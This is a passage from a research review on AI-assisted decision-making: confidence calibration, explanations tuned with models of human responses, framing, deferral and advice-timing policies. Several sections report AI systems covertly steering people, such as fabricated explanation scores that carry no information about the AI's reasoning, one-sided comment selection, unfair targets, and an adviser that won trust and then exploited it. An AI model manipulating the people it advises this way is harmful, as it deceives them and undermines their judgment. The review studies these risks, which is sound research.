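Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared the theory with real behaviour by reanalysing 15,063 answers from the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues had used. People with AI advice outperformed the AI on its own in only one task, city photographs, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with theirs. With only four tasks, many other differences between them could explain this result, and the researchers urge caution.

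Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran an experiment, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black, and revised the guess after seeing a calibrated AI's estimate. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess. The comparison is imperfect because the groups also saw different evidence.

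A fairer comparison kept the cards the same and recalibrated the AI to people's own confidence, using data from 302 other participants. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but people chose the best guess only about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was weak among people whose first guess was wrong. The researchers expect finer recalibration to help more. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can make the best decision rule more efficient to learn, which is a theoretical reason to pursue finer recalibration.

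A simpler approach corrects for how people in general perceive probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) bases this correction on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people respond to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the system shows 90% when its calibrated estimate is 80%. In experiments on rain forecasts and loans, people's decisions followed the corrected figures more closely than figures that were only calibrated, but their stated trust in the system did not change.

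Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between decisions and predictions, though, and did not test whether the decisions were more accurate.

### When people adapt to the display

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers drifts towards the confidence the AI displays, so the assumption that people don't change looks doubtful. Most of the people whose self-assessment got worse had become overconfident through this drift, and they then adopted the AI's correct predictions less often. An AI that overstates its confidence could therefore persuade people at first but make them less likely to take its advice later.

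People might also learn from experience to correct for a distorted confidence figure, such as an inflated one. In one condition of *Learning to Trust* (2026), the AI was more likely to be right when it reported *low* confidence. An ideal observer who had worked out this pattern could still have correctly judged 97% of the time whether the AI was right.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which an AI's *understated* confidence helped people once the AI was gone. In it, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They practised with a 94% accurate AI and then worked alone. One group saw the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities, another saw calibrated ones, and a third saw only its verdicts.

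Only the first group became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041 (0 is perfect). Accuracy rose by about 3 points in all three groups, so the cautious display seems to have taught people to be less certain overall, but not which cells were difficult. The researchers tested people in the same session, and the effect may not last. They also reject covert misreporting. They think the calibrated figure should stay available and any teaching version should be openly labelled.

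### Confidence in a language model's wording

Language models can overstate their confidence without giving a numerical confidence level. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that readers take an unhedged statement as a confident one. Human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and the reward models used to train language models tend to favour certainty over accuracy. Training for approval can therefore produce overconfident advice even when nobody has tried to optimise a team's decisions.

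*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how people respond to a model's confident wording. Bilingual participants saw difficult questions with the beginning of a model's response, and chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. They relied on responses that expressed strong certainty 55% to 79% of the time, depending on the language. Multiplying these rates by how often GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was overconfident gives an estimated overreliance risk of 7% to 12%. Participants saw no calibrated percentage, so they had to judge the model's certainty from its wording.

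## Can explanations and framing be tuned to steer people, and do they notice?

Designers can tune an explanation to steer people toward a particular decision, and people rate the tuned version about as highly as an ordinary one. The most direct evidence is in Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which used a model of how people respond to AI advice to change the AI's apparent reasons. Vodrahalli and colleagues had earlier used such a model to adjust how confident the AI looked. Experiments on framing show that rewording advice can also change decisions, though less consistently.

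### Tuning the reasons on the screen

The explanations in this study were lists of scores. When the AI predicted someone's income, for example, each fact about that person, such as their education or weekly working hours, had a score for how strongly it pushed the AI towards or away from its answer. Two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate such scores from the AI model itself.

Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people who saw AI recommendations with scores from these tools. For some participants, the researchers had randomly removed or enlarged some of the scores. They then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. They could use this response model to search for new scores that made a chosen decision more likely.

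Let *x* be the case, *m* the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1), *e*₁ to *eₙ* the scores, and *t* the target decision. In the notation used earlier, the search looks for the scores that maximise

*r*(*t* | *x*, *m*, *e*), where *e*₁ + … + *eₙ* must have the same sign as *m*.

Because the scores must add up in the AI's favour, the explanation still appears to support the AI's recommendation even when it is meant to steer the reader towards the opposite decision. For example, if the AI predicts a high income for a senior manager, scores of +0.5 for occupation and +0.1 for age give a plausible reason to agree. Scores of −0.2 for occupation and +0.5 for age also have a positive sum, but they give such a poor reason that a reader may reject the prediction.

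The search began with random scores and never queried the AI model, so the finished explanation matched the AI's recommendation but contained no information about how the AI had reached it.

### A target meant to help

The correct answer to a new case is unknown, so a system can't use it as its target. Li and Yin instead predicted what a person would have answered alone, combined that prediction with the AI's recommendation using an existing statistical method, and used the result as the target.

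| Task | People (training / test) | Response model's accuracy | AI alone | Target | Team accuracy compared with LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person's income above $50,000? | 78 / 310 | 74% | 73% | 76% | Higher |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 80 / 336 | 79% | 58% | 61% | Higher |
| Is this text biased? | 72 / 259 | 65% | 80% | 81% | Higher |
| Is this text toxic? | 42 / 284 | 76% | 86% | 86% | No significant difference |

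The test figures include everyone who saw LIME, SHAP or either kind of altered explanation. On toxic text, people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Only 46 people saw the helpful version on that task, so the test could also have missed a small gain.

The response model for biased text predicted only 65% of people's decisions correctly, yet the explanations built with it still worked. A designer may not need a very accurate model of people to steer them.

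The gain on biased text may also have had little to do with better judgment, since getting people to agree with the AI more often would have produced most of the available improvement. The researchers' model of unaided people was right on 55% of those cases, the AI on 80% and the target on 81%. On income and reoffending, the target was three points more accurate than the AI, so steering people away from the AI's mistakes could have helped slightly more.

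No group in the test saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation, so although the altered scores beat LIME and SHAP, they may be no better than showing no explanation.

### The same method with an unfair target

Li and Yin then tried to make decisions less fair by changing only the target. For income, the target was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. For reoffending, it was "yes" for every Black defendant and "no" for every white one. On the text tasks, the target depended on the text's political leaning or the race of the people it attacked.

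The researchers measured the gap between groups in false positives, such as predicting that someone will reoffend when they don't, and in false negatives. Compared with ordinary explanations, the altered ones significantly widened the false-positive gap in the income and reoffending tasks and the false-negative gap in the biased-text task. The false-positive gap also widened in the toxic-text task, but this was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.1). The method can therefore make decisions less fair, but it had a clear effect in only three of eight comparisons, and never on both measures in the same task.

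The search works the same way whether or not the target is a good one. A hospital that bought such a system to reduce diagnostic errors could also use it to steer doctors towards cheaper treatments. Anyone who could change the target could do this without changing the AI's recommendations.

### Did people notice?

After 15 decisions, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on usefulness, transparency, clarity, satisfaction, fit with their own reasoning, and whether they would trust the AI because of them. When the target was meant to help, none of these ratings differed significantly from those for LIME and SHAP. When the target was unfair, the only clear difference was for toxic text, where people trusted the AI more with LIME explanations (*p* < 0.01).

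A company that monitored user satisfaction would therefore probably be unable to tell helpful steering from harmful steering. Checking whether the scores add up to the AI's answer wouldn't help much either, because the correlation between their sum and the answer was similar for the unfair explanations (0.38 to 0.73) and for LIME (0.40 to 0.78).

Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal, but their survey did not include a question about whether anything seemed wrong. Each person also saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. Someone could find the scores odd, assume AI explanations are always like that, and rate the explanations a 3.

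The researchers told participants about the altered explanations only after the study, so the study could not test whether knowing about them would have changed people's decisions. It probably would have changed some, because people had little reason to care about the scores except as a report of the AI's reasoning, and the altered scores did not report that reasoning. By the definition used here, even the version that raised accuracy probably exploited its readers.

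The participants were US crowd workers whose sessions lasted six or seven minutes, so professionals who use a system for years might notice more. The study also tested only numerical scores, and only on tables and short texts.

### Choosing which reasons to show

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to explanations written by a language model. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, commented on how each fact in a profile might have led to the AI's prediction of income or reoffending. GPT-4 had no access to the AI's reasoning and was told the purpose was to increase trust in AI advice.

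In the first experiment, adding these comments to the AI's recommendation did not significantly change accuracy, whether people saw them all at once or one at a time in random order. The researchers then fitted a response model and used it to choose which comment to show next and when to stop. The target again combined the AI's recommendation with the person's predicted answer.

On the income task, people who saw the selected comments made significantly more accurate decisions than people who saw only the AI's recommendation. The researchers report no such gain on the reoffending task, although the selected comments beat comments in random order and comments ranked by the importance of the fact. Overreliance decreased in both tasks. Underreliance was not significantly lower than in the other groups that had AI advice.

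The algorithm worked largely by choosing comments that favored its target answer. When the target matched the AI's recommendation, 64% of the comments shown on income and 69% of those on reoffending supported the AI. When the target differed, only 11% and 15% did. When the algorithm tried to persuade people that the AI was right to predict a high income, one of the comments it chose most often was that the person was male. It used this stereotype because it helped produce the target answer, not because it had an unfair goal.

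This method gives people more useful information than Li and Yin's altered scores, because each comment refers to a real fact in the profile that the reader can weigh. But the reader doesn't know that the system left out other comments because they pointed away from its target. Someone who learned this might treat the comments as one-sided and be influenced less by them. Li, Zhu and colleagues call the method a "double-edged sword" and warn that an attacker could easily set a different target.

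### Recommendations, flags and options

The algorithm in *From Text to Trust* selects comments but does not reword them. Other researchers have tested wording by presenting the same or similar advice in different ways.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose whether to send medical help or the police. One AI adviser was biased towards suggesting the police for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw its output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw the same output as a flag for risk of violence.

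Without AI advice, participants showed no significant bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the call didn't mention. Non-experts responded similarly. With the flags, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity.

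The weaker wording also reduced the influence of better advice. When an unbiased model suggested the police, clinicians' odds of calling them rose by a factor of 2.7 if they read a recommendation but only 1.6 if they saw a flag. The decisions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show which wording would give higher team accuracy. Also, when the model detected no risk, one group read a recommendation to send medical help while the other saw no flag, so part of the effect may come from the absence of a message rather than the wording.

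Softer wording does not always prevent AI advice from steering people. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI listed treatment plans only as options to consider. Clinicians who saw the list chose one of those plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for clinicians without the AI. When the listed plans were poor, the share choosing them rose from 1.8% without the AI to 17.8% with it.

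A list of plans to avoid had less effect overall, but when the AI wrongly warned against a good plan, the share choosing it still fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The AI named different plans in the two conditions, and most clinicians would have avoided many of the risky ones anyway, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

Vicente and Matute (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, varying only what they told participants about the AI's accuracy. They had 175 students classify images of fictional tissue with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on 50 of 60 images but wrong on every image of one type. They told one group that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, told another that 20% were wrong, and gave a third no figure.

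On the images where the AI was wrong, students made errors 13% of the time if they had read "20% wrong", 20% if they had read "80% correct" and 29% if they had read neither. This is the order a framing effect would predict, but the only significant difference was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and only in the second half of the images with AI advice. The results are stronger evidence for telling people about errors than for phrasing it a particular way.

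Earlier results are mixed. As Vicente and Matute recount, Lacson and colleagues found that the same two phrasings changed how people used an automated aid. Kim and Song found that people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations when they saw either phrasing than when they saw no figure, and found no difference between the two phrasings.

The students also estimated afterwards how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had received no figure gave the most accurate estimate, 22% against a true rate of 17%, even though they had followed the AI's wrong advice most often. They had a fair idea of how unreliable it was but still accepted its mistakes on images they could have classified themselves.

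### Noticing the influence and changing anyway

People can also notice more personal influence and still be swayed by it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned it in advance. For half the participants, it adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their circumstances and values, but kept its recommendation and evidence the same.

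With this tailoring, the share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Adapting the AI's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. Neither change significantly affected any of seven ratings of the AI, including trust and how correct its advice seemed.

These unchanged ratings resemble Li and Yin's, but Rahman and colleagues also asked about the influence itself. Participants recognised the tailoring and said they felt more influenced, so an unchanged trust rating doesn't show that people noticed nothing. They may not have known how the AI had used their personal details, though, so we can't tell whether a full explanation would have changed their response. Because the researchers chose stocks that supported several reasonable rankings, the result also can't show whether tailoring improves decisions.

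### Could a system optimise the wording itself?

No published system seems to search over different wordings of the same advice to maximise team accuracy. The closest is the 2025 system that selects GPT-4's comments. A language model could easily supply the alternative wordings. The experiment on emergency calls suggests that an optimiser could then write "you should" where the AI is probably right and raise a flag where the person is probably right.

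Research on persuasive explanations suggests which wordings an optimiser might favour. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model write explanations for right and wrong answers to exam-style questions, and asked 205 people how much they trusted each answer. Explanations with citations or statistics in a neutral tone were among the most effective at keeping trust in wrong answers high. Flattery and emotional language generally did worse. An optimiser could therefore make advice more persuasive by making it look like careful expert writing, which would be harder for readers to recognise as manipulation than flattery.

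Fan and colleagues report that when people said they had based their rating on the explanation, which was the case for about 65% of ratings, they trusted right and wrong answers almost equally, at 4.59 and 4.53 on a seven-point scale. Across all ratings, people rated right answers about 0.37 points higher. When they relied on their own knowledge, they rated right answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Participants rated their trust but made no decisions, so the study doesn't show how many would have switched to a wrong answer.

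## Do policies for deferral and advice timing correct human biases or use them?

Policies for deferral and advice timing both correct human biases and use them, sometimes within a single policy. A system can influence people without changing the AI's confidence or reasons, by choosing who decides, whether the person sees the advice, and when. The clearest gains so far come from policies that reduce the AI's influence where it is likely to be wrong.

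### Why basic deferral gains nothing from influence

*Learning to defer* is the problem of training a system to decide when a person should answer instead. Madras and colleagues introduced it, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) splits the system into a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the person should answer.

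Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's answer to case *x*, *m* the person's answer and *y* the correct one. Let *D*(*x*) be 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. Training tries to minimise the team's error rate,

E[(1 − *D*(*x*)) · 1{*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *D*(*x*) · 1{*m* ≠ *y*}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the others. The best rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is more likely to be right.

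The person's answer *m* comes from a record. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) lists these recorded answers among the data needed before training starts. Training can change whether the system uses an answer but not the answer itself, so it doesn't reward the system for influencing the person. In the earlier notation, the response *r*(*y* | *x*, *d*) is the same for every display *d*.

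Human biases still affect which cases the system defers. If radiologists habitually overlook a certain fracture, the record contains those errors, and the system learns to decide such cases itself. It works around the bias without correcting it or using it to change anyone's decision.

When an AI can defer to a person, the most accurate classifier may not make the best team. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) explains that the classifier should make up for the person's weaknesses. Suppose that half of all scans are blurred, and a radiologist reads 80% of those correctly. One classifier is right on 90% of clear scans and 70% of blurred ones, and another is right on 95% and 55%. Because the radiologist reads the blurred scans in either case, team accuracy is 85% with the first classifier and 87.5% with the second, although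 the second is less accurate on its own.

### How influence returns

The assumption that people give a fixed answer fails once they know they are working with an AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this on the task of judging whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. In past data, which volunteers had labelled without knowing about any AI, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. A perfect choice between the two would have been right 99.4% of the time.

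The researchers then showed new participants 80 photographs that the system had deferred. For each photograph, participants were told that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither. They were significantly more accurate when told only that the AI had deferred. One possible reason is that people put in more effort when they think a case needs it.

The experiment probably overstates the harm of showing the prediction. Bondi and colleagues chose photographs so that the AI's correct and incorrect predictions were equally common, which made its predictions useless as evidence. When a real system defers, its prediction may still be correct more than half the time.

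Like the blurred-scan warning discussed earlier, the deferral message was true but shown for only some of the cases it applied to. The system had deferred all 80 photographs, so participants had just as much reason to look carefully at the 40 without the message, but the researchers didn't tell them that those had been deferred too.

A deferral policy can also change people's accuracy just by changing the mix of cases they see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three standard methods disproportionately deferred rare classes. In a set of chest X-rays where 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases while deferring about 10% of all cases.

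Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw mostly one type, whether smooth or not smooth, were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced mix. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests this was the *test-taker's effect*, in which people who expect a mix of answers start to doubt a long run of the same one. The deferral policy lowered accuracy by accident, because its training had treated the human answers as fixed. A system trained by trial and error on live outcomes could learn to use such an effect.

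### More time when the AI is unsure

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, designed a policy to weaken anchoring by giving people more time on cases where the AI was unsure. They describe a decision as a combination of three sources of evidence: the case itself, the AI's output and the person's prior expectations. Leaving out prior expectations, the odds that a person gives to an answer are

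(odds from the case)^*α* × (odds from the AI)^*β*.

Someone who weighs everything correctly has *α* and *β* equal to 1, and an anchored person has *β* above 1. Suppose the case favours "fail" by 4 to 1, and the AI's prediction should count as odds of 3 to 1 for "pass". With correct weighting, the combined odds are 4 to 3 for "fail". With *β* at 2, the AI's odds become 9 to 1 and the combined odds are 9 to 4 for "pass", so the person chooses "pass".

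In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. To induce anchoring, the researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it was that accurate. In the main task, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58.3%. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend was only just statistically significant.

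Giving people more time to decide should help when the AI is wrong, but it could also lead them to reject correct advice. Rastogi and colleagues say that when the AI is known to be right, anchoring "is actually beneficial". They prove that, if extra time raises accuracy when the AI is unsure and lowers it when the AI is confident, the best policy gives people as much time as possible on the unsure cases and as little as possible on the confident ones. This policy therefore reduces anchoring when the AI is unsure and relies on it when the AI is confident.

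A second experiment tested this policy with 479 people. The AI lacked three facts about each student that participants could see, and it was 60% accurate.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI advice, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI advice, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
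| AI advice, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same policy, with "low" or "high" confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

None of the policies made people with AI advice more accurate overall than people working alone. When the AI was unsure and wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by about 24 points, even for people who had the same 25 seconds as those working alone. Extra time barely helped unless people also saw that the AI's confidence was low. No group saw the confidence label without the time policy, so most of the benefit may have come from the label.

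The attempt to benefit from anchoring also failed. Anchoring should have made people who had only 10 seconds follow the AI more when it was confident, but they agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the equal-time and random-time groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants had come to distrust the AI because they got more time only when it was unsure.

When the AI was confident and wrong, the policy gave people the least time to catch the mistake. This probably did less harm than it would in a task with experts, since people working alone were right on only 29.8% of those cases.

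### Using anchoring when the AI is more likely to be right

An unsure AI may still be more likely to be right than the person it advises. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) therefore estimated both the AI's and the person's chance of being right on each case. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

Each participant first answered 20 cases alone. The system turned these answers into a set of if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For each new case, it found ten similar cases with known answers and used the rules to predict how the person would have answered them. It estimated the person's accuracy from the share of predicted answers that were correct, adjusted for how similar the cases were, and compared this estimate with the AI's calibrated confidence. In a preliminary study, on cases where either the person or the AI was right,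 but not both, this comparison picked the right one 76.4% of the time, versus 66.7% for a rule based only on the AI's confidence.

Ma and colleagues tried three ways of using the comparison:

- *Direct display* showed both estimates and said who was probably more accurate.
- *Adaptive workflow* showed the AI's answer at once when the AI was probably more accurate, and otherwise asked the person to answer first. The researchers say that they use anchoring bias in the first situation and encourage independent thinking in the second.
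- *Adaptive recommendation* always showed an explanation, but hid the AI's answer when the person was probably more accurate.

The AI was right 70% of the time, and people working alone were right 72.1% of the time. Among the 289 people whose answers the researchers analysed, accuracy was 75.8% with direct display, 76.7% with the adaptive workflow and 75.4% with the adaptive recommendation. People who saw the AI's answer with its confidence were right 72.0% of the time, and only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than this at the 5% level.

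Most of the improvement seems to have come from weakening anchoring. With the adaptive workflow, people followed wrong advice significantly less often than those who saw the AI's confidence, but they didn't follow correct advice significantly more often. This makes sense because the comparison group always saw the AI's answer straight away, while the adaptive workflow removed that source of anchoring for some cases. One participant said that when the AI's answer came first, "I more or less yielded to the AI's judgment."

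The policy is most dangerous when it wrongly rates the AI as more accurate, because the person then sees a wrong answer before forming their own. When the AI was wrong, people did much worse if the system had rated the AI, rather than them, as more accurate. Those cases may also have been harder for people, which could explain part of the difference. When the AI was right, hiding its recommendation deprived people of advice that could have helped them, and they did worse on those cases than people in the other two groups.

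Direct display was within a point of the adaptive workflow, so a designer may get much of the benefit by openly telling people who is likely to be right. Ma and colleagues tried less explicit methods partly because they worried that an inaccurate estimate could give doctors false confidence. But those methods use the same estimates, so they can steer a doctor just as wrongly while giving the doctor less to question. Accuracy figures can't settle whether it is ethical for a designer to deliberately use anchoring in this way.

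Any policy that delays advice also depends on people waiting for it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants decided whether trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They answered and moved on without waiting for the AI's recommendation in 103 of the 306 decisions where it was correct and 31 of the 102 where it was wrong. In about a third of decisions, a delay meant to encourage independent thinking therefore had the same effect as giving no advice.

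### Advising only when advice should help

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Gali Noti and Yiling Chen trained a policy to predict when an algorithm's estimate would be more accurate than a person's. The task was to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would commit another crime or miss a court date. People always made their own estimate first. If the policy predicted that the algorithm's estimate was more accurate, they saw it and could revise their own.

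The policy learned from 6,250 estimates that earlier participants made without advice. It uses no model of anchoring or any other bias, although having people answer first limits anchoring. Its training rewards it for identifying the better estimate, whether or not people accept the advice.

In the main experiment, 1,096 participants each judged 50 defendants. Noti and Chen scored every estimate as 1 minus the squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome (0 or 1).

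| Group | Score | Adopted the advice exactly when they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 | Not applicable |
| Advice at random times | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Advice every time | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| Learned policy | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Policy that knew the true outcomes | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The algorithm alone scored 0.801, so it still outperformed people using the learned policy. When errors were not squared, those people scored 0.622 and the algorithm about 0.60, so whether the team beat the algorithm depends on how heavily the score penalises large errors.

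The learned policy correctly judged whether to show the advice 74.1% of the time. When it was wrong, it either showed an estimate worse than the person's own or withheld a better one. It also changed the kinds of mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people using the policy wrongly labelled 22.9% of the defendants who met their release terms as high risk, compared with 38.0% for people who saw advice every time. But they missed 51.4% of those who broke the terms, compared with 41.8% under constant advice. A court that cared more about missing these defendants might prefer constant advice, despite its lower score.

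People in the random group, who saw the advice on only some cases, followed it more than twice as often as those who saw it every time. Within the random group, people who happened to receive less advice also followed it more. Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect". It made people responsive even to badly timed advice, so a system trained on their responses could do better by withholding useful advice on minor cases to increase compliance on important ones. Training doesn't reward Noti and Chen's policy for doing this, because it doesn't use people's responses to advice. They also kept the policy separate from the algorithm that estimates risk, so that the algorithm couldn't learn to distort its estimates to influence people.

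Their experiment can't show how much of the stronger response came from scarcity and how much from better timing. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), one group gets AI advice on eight tasks and another on only six. Both groups know in advance which approach the AI takes. The advice is always correct, so differences in accuracy can't distort the comparison of acceptance, but the experiment also can't measure whether scarcity increases overreliance on wrong advice.

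The learned policy also affected people's own estimates. People advised under it made first estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62.5% of cases, compared with 52.5% for people who never saw advice and 58.0% for those who always did. But Noti and Chen found only a weak improvement when they compared the first estimates with what the defendants did.

Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never predicted a risk of exactly zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People without advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People using the learned policy kept this strength, predicting zero 11.0% of the time.

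### Advising only where people will accept it

TeamRules, the 2022 system by Wolczynski and colleagues, weights each error by the chance that a person will accept the advice. It also uses that chance to decide when to give advice, showing a recommendation only if one of its rules covers the case and the predicted chance of acceptance is at least 50%.

TeamRules models how likely people are to accept advice, which depends largely on how confident they are in their own answer. Wolczynski and colleagues note that this confidence is rarely a good guide to accuracy. If someone is overconfident on some kinds of cases, TeamRules learns that advice on those cases is wasted and doesn't offer it. It adapts to the overconfidence but doesn't try to reduce it.

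The evaluations used three kinds of simulated decision-maker. The "rational" one accepted advice where its own accuracy was low and rejected it where its accuracy was high. The "irrational" one did the reverse, and the "neutral" one was usually but not always rational. On a set of loan decisions, with no cost for contradicting the person, the error rates were:

| Simulated person | Alone | With TeamRules | With rules trained only for accuracy |
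|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 22.0% | 41.2% |

TeamRules gave the simulated irrational decision-maker no advice. This prevented harmful advice but left all of the person's existing mistakes uncorrected, and those mistakes were all on cases where the person refused help. A policy that persuaded the person to reconsider some of those cases could have done much better, but TeamRules treats whether the person accepts advice as fixed.

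TeamRules gives errors more weight where people are likely to accept its advice, so training focuses on avoiding errors there. This protects people who accept advice too readily. The protection depends on predicting acceptance correctly, and in the main comparisons the researchers gave the system perfect knowledge of the simulated person.

### Is following the AI anchoring or sensible weighting?

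In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), Jason Collins objects that Rastogi and colleagues' participants may not have been biased. They had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases confirmed it, so following its advice was reasonable even if it sometimes led to a wrong answer.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a person is right 62% of the time, as participants without advice were, and their errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI were 85% accurate, it would be right in 78% of the cases where the two disagreed, so switching to its answer would usually be wise. At its true accuracy of 60%, it would be right in only 48% of them. Participants may have switched because they believed the researchers' claim that the AI was 85% accurate.

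Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations, even within Rastogi and colleagues' model. The odds that an AI is right are 3 to 1 if it is 75% accurate and 9 to 1 if it is 90% accurate. An anchored person with *β* = 2 squares the 3 to 1 odds and gets 9 to 1, so they make the same decisions about the 75% accurate AI as an unbiased person who thinks it is 90% accurate.

The effect of extra time doesn't settle the question either, because an unbiased person with 25 seconds instead of 10 can also find more evidence in the student's record and will disagree more often with a reversed prediction. The effect of showing the AI's confidence fits Collins's explanation somewhat better. Participants resisted wrong advice more when they saw that the AI was unsure, whereas extra time without this information made little difference.

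*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, has a similar problem. Participants made an estimate, saw the AI's and then revised their own. On average they moved 51% of the way towards the AI's estimate, which the paper describes as moderate anchoring. But if two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best simple combination is their average, which means moving 50% of the way. Moving too little would be a sign that participants were anchoring on their own first estimate.

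Better evidence would come from changing something that shouldn't affect an unbiased person. One test is to give everyone the same case, advice and accurate description of the AI, and vary only whether they see the advice before or after making their own estimate. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should reach the same answer either way. Ma and colleagues changed the order only on cases where they expected the person to be more accurate, so their experiment is suggestive but isn't a clean test. Another test is to show people a number they know to be random, as Tversky and Kahneman did with a wheel of fortune. If people's estimates move towards that number, the shift can't come from weighing evidence sensibly.

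Collins also argues that people usually give algorithms too little weight. He reanalysed data from Dietvorst and colleagues and found that people who could change ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate on average. Noti and Chen similarly found that people who always saw the algorithm's estimate moved only about a third of the way towards it, although the algorithm was more accurate than people working alone. Relying on the algorithm less would probably have lowered their scores.

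The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, who may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. For such workers, paying for accuracy might reduce overreliance more than changing when the advice appears.

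## What does reinforcement learning discover about the people it advises?

Reinforcement learning can discover when people follow advice, when they ignore it and what makes them trust its source. It uses rewards to teach a system which action works best in each situation. One adviser trained for team accuracy learned mainly to withhold advice when the AI was wrong, which helped people without clearly exploiting them. In an earlier experiment with a different reward, similar training produced a system that won people's trust and then exploited it.

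### States, actions and rewards

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues trained an adviser for a task about exercise. Participants read about a fictional person, such as an obese 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible, and chose between two sets of exercises for that person. A kinesiology expert had determined which set was better.

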